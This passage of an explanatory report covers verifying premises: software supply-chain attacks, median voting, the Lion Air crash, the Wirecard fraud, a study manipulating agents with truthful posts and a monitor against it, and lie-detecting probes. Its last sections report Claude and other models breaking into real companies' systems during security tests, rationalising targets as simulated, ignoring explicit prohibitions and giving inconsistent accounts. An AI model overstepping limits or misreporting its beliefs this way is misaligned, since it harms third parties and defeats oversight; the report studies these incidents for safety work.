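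Every statement in the resulting records was accurate. They named TanStack's real repository and release workflow, and the real build service. A user who required packages to come from the expected builder would have accepted these, because they did come from it. The worm then spread to more than 170 packages from other publishers, including the AI company Mistral.

Kurmi (2026), of StepSecurity, the company that detected the attack, reported that the packages carried valid level 3 records. SLSA's maintainers reply that the signatures were valid but the build platform never met level 3, which requires platforms to prevent one build from poisoning another's cache. npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2. The maintainers are defending their own standard, but the requirement is explicit, and the shared cache plainly violated it. They also concede that level 3 can't establish whether the code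 was well-intentioned, and that isolation only shifts trust to whoever runs the platform.

Both release runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure", a clue that was available outside the provenance. The runs failed because TanStack's own tests caught a problem, but only after the attacker had used the stolen token. According to SLSA, an alarm for packages published during failed runs would have gone off within minutes. Standard tools for verifying provenance don't check a run's status.

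The table compares what different checks would have done. Its last column adds a simpler case, in which a trusted maintainer approves malicious code.

| Check | SolarWinds | TanStack | Malicious code that a maintainer approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | passes | passes | passes |
| Expected builder and source | passes | passes | passes |
| Build isolation at SLSA level 3 | makes the attack harder | prevents this route | no effect |
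| Independent rebuild from the stored source | exposes it | exposes it | no effect |

For the last case, version 1.2 of SLSA adds a source code track, which records whether reviews took place and who took part. A user could then refuse packages whose code only one person had seen. But if two reviewers approve a well-disguised back door, the record that two people reviewed the code will still be accurate. The finance manager who approved the £48,000 payment after reading the forged notice was similarly deceived.

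### Recalling everything that used a bad item

Once developers discover a malicious package, they have to find everything that contains it. They can start a list with that package, add every item built from anything on the list, and repeat until there is nothing new to add. This follows the provenance graph forwards, and it works only if each item's record lists its exact components. Software teams keep such records in lock files, which fix the version and hash of every package in a project, and in software bills of materials, which list a product's components for its customers.

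Suppose version 2.4.1 of parcel-quote is malicious and a shop uses the package in several products.

| Product | Recorded ingredient | On the recall list? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout, Monday's build | parcel-quote 2.4.0, with its hash | no |
| Checkout, Tuesday's build | parcel-quote 2.4.1, with its hash | yes |
| Mobile app, Wednesday's build | Tuesday's checkout | yes, at one remove |
| Returns page, Tuesday's build | "parcel-quote 2, latest version" | unknown |

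The shop can clear Monday's checkout at once, but it has to treat the returns page as suspect because nobody recorded which version "latest" meant that day. Poor records make a recall larger, and a cautious investigator ends up rebuilding things that were never affected.

The list shows which products might be harmful, but not which ones did harm or what they did while in use. Kurmi describes the TanStack worm as spreading by stealing secrets from build systems, so a developer who replaced the bad package with a clean one still had to cancel every password and key the worm could have read.

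### What carries over to agents

Most of this practice suits agents. A forensic examiner hashes a disk before doing anything else with it, and a harness could hash message 7731 on arrival, before the model reads it or any software shortens it. The company could later prove that the notice in its archive is the text it received. As with the laptop, the hash would not cover anything that happened before the message arrived. An outsider would also still want a copy of the hash from a second writer, such as the independent ledger in the *Hearsay* study.

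The handovers need records too, from the notice to the memory note in March and from the note to the payment in June. Each step would record, in the style of in-toto, the hashes of what it received and what it produced, so a note altered in May would no longer match its recorded hash. Before the June payment, the harness could check the note's hash and whether anyone had withdrawn the notice. Both checks matter because the note could be unaltered even if the company had learned in April that the notice was forged. If the harness had also recorded which inputs each run received, the company could search these records for every decision that drew on the notice.

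The independent rebuild, the only check in the table that exposed both software attacks, doesn't carry over to an agent's premises. A rebuild works because the source code and the instructions fully determine what the package should be, so a stranger can compute the correct hash for parcel-quote without asking the developers. Nobody can check who owns the account ending 4471 this way, because no source code determines the owner.

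Running the agent again is a poor substitute for a rebuild. Two untampered runs may differ in wording, which a company could allow for by comparing only the payee and the amount. But a second agent that reads the same forged notice will probably pay the same account. Having two companies fetch the supplier's web page separately and compare hashes is closer to a rebuild. It would expose a copy that one of them had edited, but the hashes will still match if a criminal has changed the page itself.

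## How can a premise be checked against the world?

To find out whether the supplier owns the account ending 4471, the purchasing company needs a report whose content depends on who owns the account. Any one report may be wrong, so people look for several, but these help less if they could all be wrong for the same reason.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose three sources answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is wrong one time in ten. If their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one makes errors by the others no more likely, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If two of them copied the third, that chance is one in ten.

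| | Three independent sources | One source and two copies |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 72.9% | 90% |
| The sources disagree | 27% | never |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 10% |

Suppose three sources are each right nine times for every time they are wrong. If they are independent, then when they agree they are right 729 times for every time they are wrong. If they are all copies of one source, their agreement is no more reliable than that source alone.

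Independent sources with this error rate would disagree on about a quarter of questions. If three sources never disagree, they may be very accurate, or they may be copying each other.

We can rarely be certain that sources are independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all three share an origin. The chance that all are wrong is then 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.6%, six times the figure for sources known to be independent. Adding seven more sources with the same 5% risk lowers it only to 0.5%. Using the tracing methods described earlier to find out whether the sources share an origin would help more than collecting more reports.

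Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers. Two clerks who each mistype an account number will rarely type the same wrong number, so matching entries are unlikely to contain a typing error. But the entries would also match if both clerks correctly copied a forged number.

### Taking the median

When the reports are numbers, such as prices, a standard method is to take the median, the middle value when sorted. If there is an odd number of reports and fewer than half are faulty, the median lies between the lowest and highest sound reports.

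If at most two of five reports are faulty, at least one of any three is sound. Three of the five, counting the median itself, are at or above the median, so the median can't be higher than every sound report. By the same argument from below, it can't be lower than every sound report. In general, the median of 2*f* + 1 reports stays within the range of the sound ones if at most *f* are faulty, however extreme the faulty ones are.

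Suppose Compound had taken its price for DAI, the dollar-linked currency in the earlier liquidations, from five sources (the prices are invented).

| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00, $1.01, $1.02, $1.30, $1.30 | $1.126 | $1.02 |
| $1.00, $1.01, $1.30, $1.30, $1.30 | $1.182 | $1.30 |

The borrower in the earlier example owed 100 DAI and could owe at most $112.50 before facing liquidation. With two faulty reports, the mean would put the debt at $112.60 and allow liquidation, while the median would put it at $102. With three faulty reports, the median would no longer protect the borrower either.

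Account numbers have no meaningful middle value, so the company would have to take a majority vote instead. If fewer than half the sources are faulty and the rest all give the same number, the majority is right.

### Errors that an attacker arranges

If each of five sources is independently faulty one time in ten, the chance that three or more are faulty at once is about 0.9%. This figure applies to accidental faults. An attacker who needs three faulty sources will target the three that are easiest to corrupt. In the false consensus attack described earlier, one person writes all three agreeing pages.

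An attacker may also have to corrupt fewer sources than it seems. A criminal with access to the supplier's email account can send the notice, attach a matching invoice and include a telephone number that an accomplice answers. The company would count three confirmations, all of which depend on one stolen password. It is more useful to count the separate break-ins that a false answer would require. Calling a number already on file adds one, because access to the email account doesn't give the criminal control of that telephone line.

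### Lion Air flight 610

A second source is useful only if it informs the decision. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Australia's transport safety agency, the ATSB, helped the Indonesian investigators download and analyse the flight recorder data.

The aircraft had two sensors, one on each side, that measured its angle to the oncoming air. If that angle is too high, the wings can lose lift and stall. Software called MCAS relied on one of the sensors and pushed the nose down when the angle seemed too high. Keneally (2019), in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*, writes that maintenance staff had replaced the left sensor the day before the crash, and that the installation left it with a 21-degree error nobody detected.

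The flight data recorder held both readings. *Case Study Lion Air 610*, from the aviation website Code7700, reports that the left and right readings differed by about 21 degrees until the recording ended. Fortune (2018) reported that the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall while the copilot's did not.

A difference of 21 degrees shows that at least one sensor was wrong, but not which one. The software could have taken the median of three sensors, but with two it could only have treated the disagreement as a reason not to act. Investigators had more evidence, including the maintenance history. The official *PK-LQP Final Report* covers the records of both the removed sensor and its replacement, by serial number.

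AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that investigators found MCAS vulnerable to sensor errors because it relied on a single sensor. They also faulted Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response. Boeing had expected pilots to react within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* explains that Boeing then redesigned MCAS to compare the sensors' readings and activate only if they agree.

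Requiring two sensors to agree makes the software unavailable more often. Suppose each sensor fails independently on one flight in a thousand (an invented rate). Software that uses one sensor gets a false reading at that rate, while software that needs both to agree will act on a false reading at most once in a million flights but will be unavailable on about two flights in a thousand. This is worthwhile when doing nothing is fairly safe, as it usually is with a supplier's payment. Requiring agreement would not help if one workshop had fitted both sensors with the same error.

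An agent's log can record a mismatch, as the flight recorder did. Suppose the harness keeps the supplier's old account number, ending in 3056, alongside the notice giving one ending in 4471. An investigator can see the mismatch after the money has gone, but the agent needed to act on it before paying. It is also weaker evidence than the mismatch on the aircraft, because the supplier may have changed banks, whereas both sensors measured the same thing at the same moment.

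### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, had several documents that agreed about money in the bank. In some countries it relied on partner companies to process card payments. Wirecard said these partners paid large sums into escrow accounts that a trustee held for it at a bank in Singapore. On 22 June 2020 Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion in escrow accounts was missing, according to the *Fast Track Peer Review Report* by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator.

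Wirecard's supervisory board had earlier hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate press allegations about the partner business. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation*, dated 27 April 2020, sets out the evidence for 2016 to 2018.

| Evidence | Where it came from | What it could show about the escrow money |
|---|---|---|
| Balance confirmations | the trustee | that the trustee claimed to hold it |
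| Entries in Wirecard's books | the trustee's confirmations | nothing further |
| Statements for €85 million of other payments | Wirecard's own bank | nothing, because the money went to different accounts |
| Statements and confirmations from the Singapore bank | KPMG never received any | whether the bank held it |

KPMG found no discrepancy between Wirecard's books and the trustee's confirmations. This agreement could not corroborate the balances, because Wirecard had based its entries on those same confirmations, recording each new balance as a single sum. About €1 billion of payments into the escrow accounts rested on the trustee's word.

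The accounting firm EY had audited Wirecard for close to a decade. Citing the Financial Times, Fortune (2020) reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee to verify that the money was in Singapore. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that critics have blamed EY for not requesting documents directly from the bank. EY has pointed to Singapore's bank secrecy laws. The newspaper also describes a missed warning in March 2016, when a statement by the trustee almost exposed the truth. Wirecard's managers hurried to explain it, and the trustee, whose own reliability was in doubt, then confirmed to EY that he held the cash.

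#### Asking the bank

A direct request to the bank is better evidence only if it reaches the bank. In the fraud at Parmalat, an Italian company that collapsed in 2003, the company had its auditors send a confirmation request to an address that belonged to one of the company's lawyers, according to Fortune. The auditors made the same mistake as someone who checks a forged notice by calling the telephone number printed on it.

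Even an answer from inside a bank may not be enough. By early 2020, a new trustee was said to hold Wirecard's money at two other banks. KPMG received scans of confirmations from both banks, addressed to EY, that named Wirecard companies as the beneficiaries. During a visit in March, an employee at a branch of one bank told KPMG the same thing. KPMG still declined to judge the confirmations reliable until the responsible departments at the banks replied to it directly. The pandemic had delayed those replies.

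That caution was justified. According to BTW Media, Wirecard reported on 18 June that EY could not obtain sufficient evidence for the €1.9 billion and that there were signs of spurious confirmations. Four days later, Wirecard's board said the money probably did not exist. A Munich court later voided the accounts for 2017 and 2018, and did not need to decide whether particular bank confirmations were forged.

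#### Large amounts of matching data

KPMG also received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019 from a platform run by Wirecard. It compared them with the partners' statements and found differences of at most 0.017%. KPMG presented this as an interim result and drew no conclusions about earlier years. Such a close match makes arithmetic errors unlikely, but it can't show that cardholders made the payments if the same people could have produced both sets of figures.

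KPMG concluded that it could not say whether the revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed. Under the rules in the same-records lemma, this counts as "undecidable". But Wirecard maintained in *Key aspects of the KPMG report* (2020), issued six days after the date of KPMG's report, that the revenues had been "verified" to the standard of an annual audit, and listed confirmations from the partners and the trustee.

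Germany's audit regulator disagreed about what such an audit required. It fined EY €500,000 and barred it from auditing certain kinds of companies for two years, according to The Independent. In a review published in April 2024, the regulator called EY's audit opinions "objectively inaccurate", PYMNTS reported. EY did not challenge the decision in court but said this did not mean it agreed with the findings.

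Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), prepared for the German parliament's inquiry, examined EY's working papers and found that the partners' invoices had no numbers or signatures, so nobody could match an invoice to a payment. It also cites a German auditing standard, which warns that a company's report can mislead even when every detail in it is correct, for example by leaving things out or suggesting false connections.

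### True reports and an unsupported conclusion

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested whether AI agents fall for this. They took 4,950 Twitter posts about six news events, including the 2014 Sydney café siege and the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. From these posts, they built feeds that promoted 1,090 rumours without stating any of them as fact.

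1. A "writer" selects true reports and drafts an account that makes the rumour plausible.
2. An "editor" cuts the account into short posts and arranges their order.
3. A "director" checks each post against the original reports and sends weak drafts back. GPT-4.1-mini plays all three parts.
4. The agent under test reads the feed and reports what it thinks happened. Only then does it learn the rumour and judge whether the feed supports it.

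In one case, the posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. The agent concluded that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths. In another case, a count of 13 people appeared among reports about hostages, and the agent took it to be the number of hostages.

Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Acceptance rates ranged from 42.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku. Some of the rumours were false and others were only unverified, so the rates measure how often models accepted unsupported claims, not how often they were wrong about the event. Most of the models were small or old by late 2026. The newest Claude model tested had the lowest rate, so current models may be harder to mislead, but the study did not include them.

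The order and wording of the posts affected how often rumours were accepted. For the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the acceptance rate was 77.0% with the full procedure and 26.8% with a single prompt. Asking two of the smaller models to reason step by step made them slightly more likely to accept a rumour.

#### Voting and review

Hu and colleagues then tried two common safeguards. In the first, five runs of an agent voted, and the majority decided. In the second, another model acted as judge, with access to the feed and all five reports. Acceptance was 59.6% to 75.0% after the vote and 57.7% to 69.5% after the judge's review, depending on the group of models.

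Voting couldn't be expected to help here. It improves accuracy when each voter is right more than half the time and the errors are independent. If each of five independent voters accepted a rumour 70% of the time, the majority would accept it about 84% of the time. The study's voters weren't independent. They all read the same misleading feed, which made them closer to one source than to five. The judge had the same feed, along with five explanations of why the rumour seemed true.

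The problem was an unsupported connection that the agent had drawn between the posts. Checking each post would not have exposed it, because every post had already passed a check against the original reports.

### A monitor that looks for direct support

Measuring which posts influence an agent doesn't show whether the agent was right to be persuaded. In a separate test on six small models, removing the most influential post overturned an acceptance in 15.5% of feeds, compared with 4.8% when a random post was removed. But sound evidence produced similar patterns of influence.

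Hu and colleagues therefore built Grounded Monitor, which checks support directly. GPT-4.1-mini compares each post with the claim and gives it one of four labels. The post may establish the claim if accurate, merely suggest it, count against it, or be irrelevant. The monitor then calculates how strongly the feed promotes the claim:

promotion = (*g* + *s* − *u*) / (half the number of posts, rounded up)

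Here *g* is the number of posts that would establish the claim, *s* the number that suggest it and *u* the number that count against it. The monitor limits the result to between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm if promotion is at least 0.5 and *g* is zero.

The study uses the claim "The airport has closed" as an illustration. In a made-up feed of seven posts, five describe delays and stranded passengers, one reports that a flight has just left, and one is about something else. Promotion is (0 + 5 − 1) / 4, or 1, and no post establishes the closure, so the alarm goes off. If an eighth post quotes an official notice of closure, *g* becomes 1 and the alarm does not go off.

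When the alarm goes off, the agent receives a warning that no post establishes the claim. It can also answer "uncertain", an option it didn't have before. The test covered 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and the same procedure was used to build the feeds for both. An answer counted as correct if the agent accepted a true claim or declined to accept a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with the original names and by 5.6 to 13.7 points in new feeds written with fictional names.

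#### How much the monitor adds

The gains are less impressive when compared with an agent that accepted nothing, which would be right about all 158 rumours and wrong about all 80 true claims, for an accuracy of 66.4%. With the monitor, the four models reached 68.3% to 76.8% on the feeds with fictional names, and each did worse on the original feeds. Some of the improvement may come from a general reluctance to accept claims. The experiment introduced the warning and the new "uncertain" option together, so it can't separate their effects. All four models were small open ones, with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

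The monitor checks one post at a time, but true conclusions often depend on several. For example, showing that a plane descended rapidly takes two altitude readings and the time between them. The monitor found direct support in only 38.8% of the feeds about true claims, so an agent that followed it strictly would reject most of those claims.

Grounded Monitor also treats each post as accurate when it looks for evidence, so the forged notice would count as direct support for the new account number. It can catch an agent that reads too much into true statements, but it would miss a plain lie.

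### Which claims software can verify

The study's results also differ by type of claim. Hu and colleagues divided the claims into single facts, such as a death toll or a suspect's identity, and interpretations that draw on several reports. The last two columns below, calculated from their counts, compare an agent that accepts a claim only if the monitor finds direct support with one that accepts no claims.

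| Type of claim | True claims with direct support | Rumours with direct support | Accuracy when following the check | Accuracy when accepting nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact ("11 people died") | 29 of 72 | 8 of 120 | 73% | 63% |
| Interpretation ("the plane descended rapidly") | 2 of 8 | 2 of 38 | 83% | 83% |

The check is about ten percentage points more accurate than rejecting every claim when the claims are single facts, but no more accurate when they are interpretations. Accuracy is higher on interpretations only because most of those claims were rumours. The sample contained eight true interpretations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

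Claims about the agent's own actions are easier to check. Basu's signed-receipt software, which compares an agent's statements with its tool calls, caught roughly nine in ten planted errors. It had an authoritative record to compare with, whereas Grounded Monitor had only the posts. Both tests used material that researchers had constructed. A simple program could determine who owns an account in the same way if it had access to the receiving bank's customer file.

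### Premises that no timely check can settle

Some premises have no authoritative record that anyone can consult before the decision.

| Type of premise | Example | What prevents a timely check | What the company can check instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | the supplier will deliver by June | the event hasn't happened | the supplier's past deliveries and present stock |
| Intention | the supplier means to renew the contract | only the supplier knows, and it may change its mind | whether it has signed anything binding |
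| Private fact | the supplier owns the account ending 4471 | the bank knows but may not be free to say | an answer that the account holder authorises |

A forecast can be reasonable and still turn out wrong, so one late delivery doesn't show that the forecast for it was bad. But if a source gives each of 50 deliveries an 80% chance of arriving on time, about 40 should do so, and a much lower number would be a reason to distrust the source's next forecast. Even a good record doesn't establish that the next delivery will arrive on time.

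Intentions are easy to read into events. One of the rumours in the study by Hu and colleagues was that police in Ferguson, Missouri, were leading a smear campaign against Michael Brown, whom an officer had shot dead. According to the posts, police had released video footage and coverage had turned to Brown's character. In the study's example, the agent accepted the rumour in all five runs. Those events fit a deliberate campaign, but they also fit other motives, and more reports of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation was right. A company that depends on a supplier's intentions can ask for a contract with a penalty. It still won't know what the supplier intends, but it will have a signed commitment it can verify and a remedy if the supplier withdraws.

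A private fact already has an answer, but the difficulty is getting access to it. EY gave bank secrecy as its explanation in Singapore, and the purchasing company has no right to inspect another bank's customer file. The company can sometimes get round this with a test that only the account holder should pass. It could send a small random sum, say £3.17, to the account ending 4471, then call the supplier on the number already on file and ask how much arrived. A supplier who doesn't own the account can't see the payment. This test would also expose a mistyped digit, which a call asking only whether the notice is genuine would not. An accomplice in the supplier's office could still pass on the right amount.

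A deadline can also make an ordinary fact impossible to check. If the bank takes three days to answer and the payment is due tomorrow, the company has to decide without the answer. It can ask the supplier for an extension, or pay the old account if the supplier confirms by telephone that it is still open. If neither is possible, the company must weigh the cost of paying late against the risk of losing £48,000.

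## Can anyone tell what the agent believed?

After losing the £48,000, the purchasing company may ask whether its agent believed the forged notice, because the answer affects what the company should fix. Better information might have prevented the payment if the notice deceived the agent, but it might have made no difference if the agent had doubts and paid anyway.

### Three meanings of "belief"

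People who say that a model believes something can mean at least three things, and each calls for different evidence.

| Meaning | Evidence | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| What the model states | its written reasoning and its answers to questions | the agent writes "the supplier has moved banks" |
| What best explains its behaviour as conditions change | reruns with altered inputs | the agent pays the new account only if something says the supplier has moved |
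| What its activations encode, meaning the numbers it computes as it processes text | tools that interpret those numbers | a detector finds signs that the model treats the notice as true |

The three can conflict, as they can in people. If someone says the ice will hold but walks around the lake, their words and actions suggest different beliefs.

### A working definition

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, needed a definition precise enough to label data. They train probes, which are classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect statements that the model believes are false. They write Bel_M(*s* | *C*) for "model *M* believes statement *s* in context *C*", where the context is everything before the model's reply. The model counts as believing *s* if any one of these conditions holds:

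1. **Contextual evidence.** The context contains clear evidence for *s*, such as a tool result that states it.
2. **Neutral elicitation.** Something in the context pushes the model to deny *s*, because of how its developer trained it. With the smallest edit that removes this pressure, the model very probably asserts *s*.
3. **Training.** The model did well on training documents that it could have predicted only by learning *s*.

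By the first condition, the purchasing agent believed that the supplier used the account ending 4471, because message 7731 said so. An auditor could establish this from a log that kept the inputs. But the condition only identifies what the agent had reason to believe, so an agent that misread the message would count as believing the same thing. If a second message said that the account had not changed, the agent could count as believing both messages.

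The second condition is closer to the everyday idea of belief but harder to apply, because the experimenter has to know which pressures training created and remove one without adding another. The third requires knowledge of the training data, which outsiders rarely have. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something, and that their approach avoids only some of the conceptual problems.

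Even so, their probes found information that no transcript contained. In one test, the researchers trained one of two versions of a model to have a hidden goal. Both versions denied having it, so the one with the goal was lying. With the written reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, yet the best probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials as lies.

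The researchers could score this test because they knew how each version had been trained. Nobody has a comparable way to check a probe's results on an ordinary agent. The probes were also trained on mostly artificial examples, only 5.5% of which included reasoning. And a probe that detects lies may not flag a model whose own reasoning has led it to a false belief, which is one possible explanation of the case below.

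### Four attacks during security tests

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that four of its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a fictional organisation's network. The operator's prompts included a false premise, that the models had no internet access. They did have access, because someone had misconfigured the test environment. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

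| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | part of a simulation |
| Internal research model | broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped | part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | in four runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | real, but part of the exercise |
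| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | broke into a third party's system after trying to abandon an impossible task | part of the exercise |

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in order to check them.

Anthropic reported the first three incidents on 30 July and wrote that in most cases the models acted "while holding a false belief about whether the environment was real" (quoted in Hua 2026, *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*). Anthropic therefore judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the models' own aims or conduct. Hua doubted that anyone could know from the written reasoning that the models held this belief, and suspected that they adopted whatever beliefs let them finish the task. Hua also asked whether Anthropic had tried inserting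 a contrary thought into the reasoning or had examined the models' activations.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that used both methods and withdrew the earlier conclusion. Anthropic regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the attacks to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. In July, Anthropic had the transcripts of the three incidents but not the experiments.

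### Reading the reasoning

The simplest method is to read what a model writes to itself between actions. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described 72% of the tool outputs as part of a simulation, did not address whether another 27% were simulated, and clearly labelled only about 1% as signs of the real internet. In one of those last cases, it wrote that a website's protection against bots looked real. At the next action, it wrote that publishing a malicious package on the real site would not be acceptable, then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated.

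Anthropic then showed the same outputs one at a time to separate instances of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. It did the same for the period when the internal research model was testing whether its internet access was real.

| Model | Outputs judged real when shown alone | Outputs labelled real during the run |
|---|---|---|
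| Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% |
| Internal research model | 66% | 31% |

Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but rarely did so during the run. Bias does not explain the whole gap, because the separate instances had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. They also lacked the operator's statement that there was no internet access, which gave the original model good reason to be sceptical at first.

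That reason should have weakened as the signs accumulated. Suppose the model began with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign of realism was three times as likely on the real internet (both figures are invented). After five independent signs, the odds would be 243 to 99 in favour of the real internet, or about 71%. But the signs might not be independent, because a perfect replica of the internet would produce all of them. The model couldn't use any tool output to distinguish such a replica from the real internet, just as a reader can't use the payment log to distinguish a genuine notice from a forged one. But a model that couldn't tell would still have had a reason to stop, since a mistake would harm strangers.

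### Asking the model

A second method is to cut the transcript, insert a question and collect the model's answers. Anthropic did this at many points in Mythos 5's transcript, asking whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on the malicious package, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It then jumped to about 40% just after the harness replaced the transcript with a summary for the second time.

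These answers also depended on factors unrelated to the evidence. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary follow-ups and 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that no operator would read. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of those cases, the model withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less.

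Opus 4.7 changed its answer in the other direction. When asked whether it had permission to access the real company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had granted the permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no permission. The second question may have made the model consider something it had overlooked, or may have signalled the expected answer. Either way, the concession does not establish what the model believed during the attack.

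The internal research model's apparent candour has the same problem. When Anthropic suggested to the model that its reasoning had been biased, it at least partly agreed every time. A model that tends to agree with its questioner might do the same even if its reasoning had been sound.

### Rerunning an edited transcript

Edited replay, which Anthropic calls resampling, tests what a model does instead of asking it for an explanation. An investigator picks a point in the transcript, changes something the model had read, and runs the model from there many times. Another model usually supplies the tool outputs, so nothing reaches a real system. The investigator compares how often the action under investigation occurs with and without the change.

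This tests reliance directly by showing whether the decision changes when the premise does. Suppose the purchasing company reruns its agent 20 times under each of four conditions, starting each run just after the agent has read the notice and an invoice with the same new account number. The results are invented.

| Change to the transcript | Runs that pay the account ending 4471 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 |
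| Remove the notice | 19 of 20 |
| Remove the notice and the invoice | 0 of 20 |
| Keep both, but add a report from the bank that the account belongs to someone else | 1 of 20 |

The agent might have written that it paid because of the notice, but the second row shows that it would nearly always have paid without the notice. The third row shows that it needed at least one of the two documents. The last row tests the premise itself by contradicting it. These results show what influenced the agent, but not whether the documents justified the payment.

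Anthropic's replays gave quite different results for the three models.

| Model | Change | Measure | Without the change | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | signs that the internet is real | says that the target may be real | about 11% | 88% |
| Mythos 5 | the same signs | acts outside the exercise | about 45% | about 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | a record showing that the company is years old | acts against the company | 69% | 67% |
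| Opus 4.7 | a banner on the company's system forbidding access | acts against the company | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | a note from the operator forbidding access | acts against the company | 69% | 0% |
| Internal research model | a fictional name in place of the real company's | stops within ten actions | 5.5% | 0% |
| Internal research model | a statement in its own reasoning that the company is real | stops within ten actions | 5.5% | 100% |

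Opus 4.7 already described its target as real, so more evidence that the target was real made no difference. It relied on the premise that it had permission. Its written reasoning would not have made that reliance obvious, because in replays it questioned ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time.

The figures for Mythos 5 come from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. The added signs changed what it said much more than what it did. In one replay, it wrote that the site looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding anyway. But when Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

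On this evidence, Mythos 5 relied on the premise that its targets were simulated, because it dropped the plan when that premise was flatly contradicted. Complete indifference to real harm doesn't easily explain this. But Mythos 5 was also willing to continue while stating that the premise might be false, which an honest mistake doesn't explain.

The internal research model's assigned target had shut down, and its original instructions gave it no way to end the task. Another replay kept the evidence the same but let the model stop without penalty. In every run, it gave up within four turns of finding the target gone. The pressure to finish an impossible task may have contributed to the model's belief in a replica internet.

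### A second set of replays

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests. It had run one security challenge 122 times across several models, and discovered in July 2026 that agents had targeted real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions UK AISI catalogued. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was deliberately switched on in these tests, and 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs went beyond the intended scope.

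In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the most serious run, in which the model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. They returned to the moment before it submitted the code and edited the summary it was working from. The edits stated or implied that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

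After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 edits it attacked in every observed run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

Six of the seven models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result partly depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

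The researchers also examined the models' arguments. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although a human who uses such tools would have the same file. The team identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless reasoning alone would probably have produced some errors in the other direction.

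AISI and Anthropic discussed their findings, so their investigations are not fully independent. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four earlier incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings from either investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR did publish, is based only on that August report and not on an investigation of the incidents. For now, most of the evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which built the models. However, Anthropic has revised its account to its own disadvantage and released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to check.

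### Where edited replay can mislead

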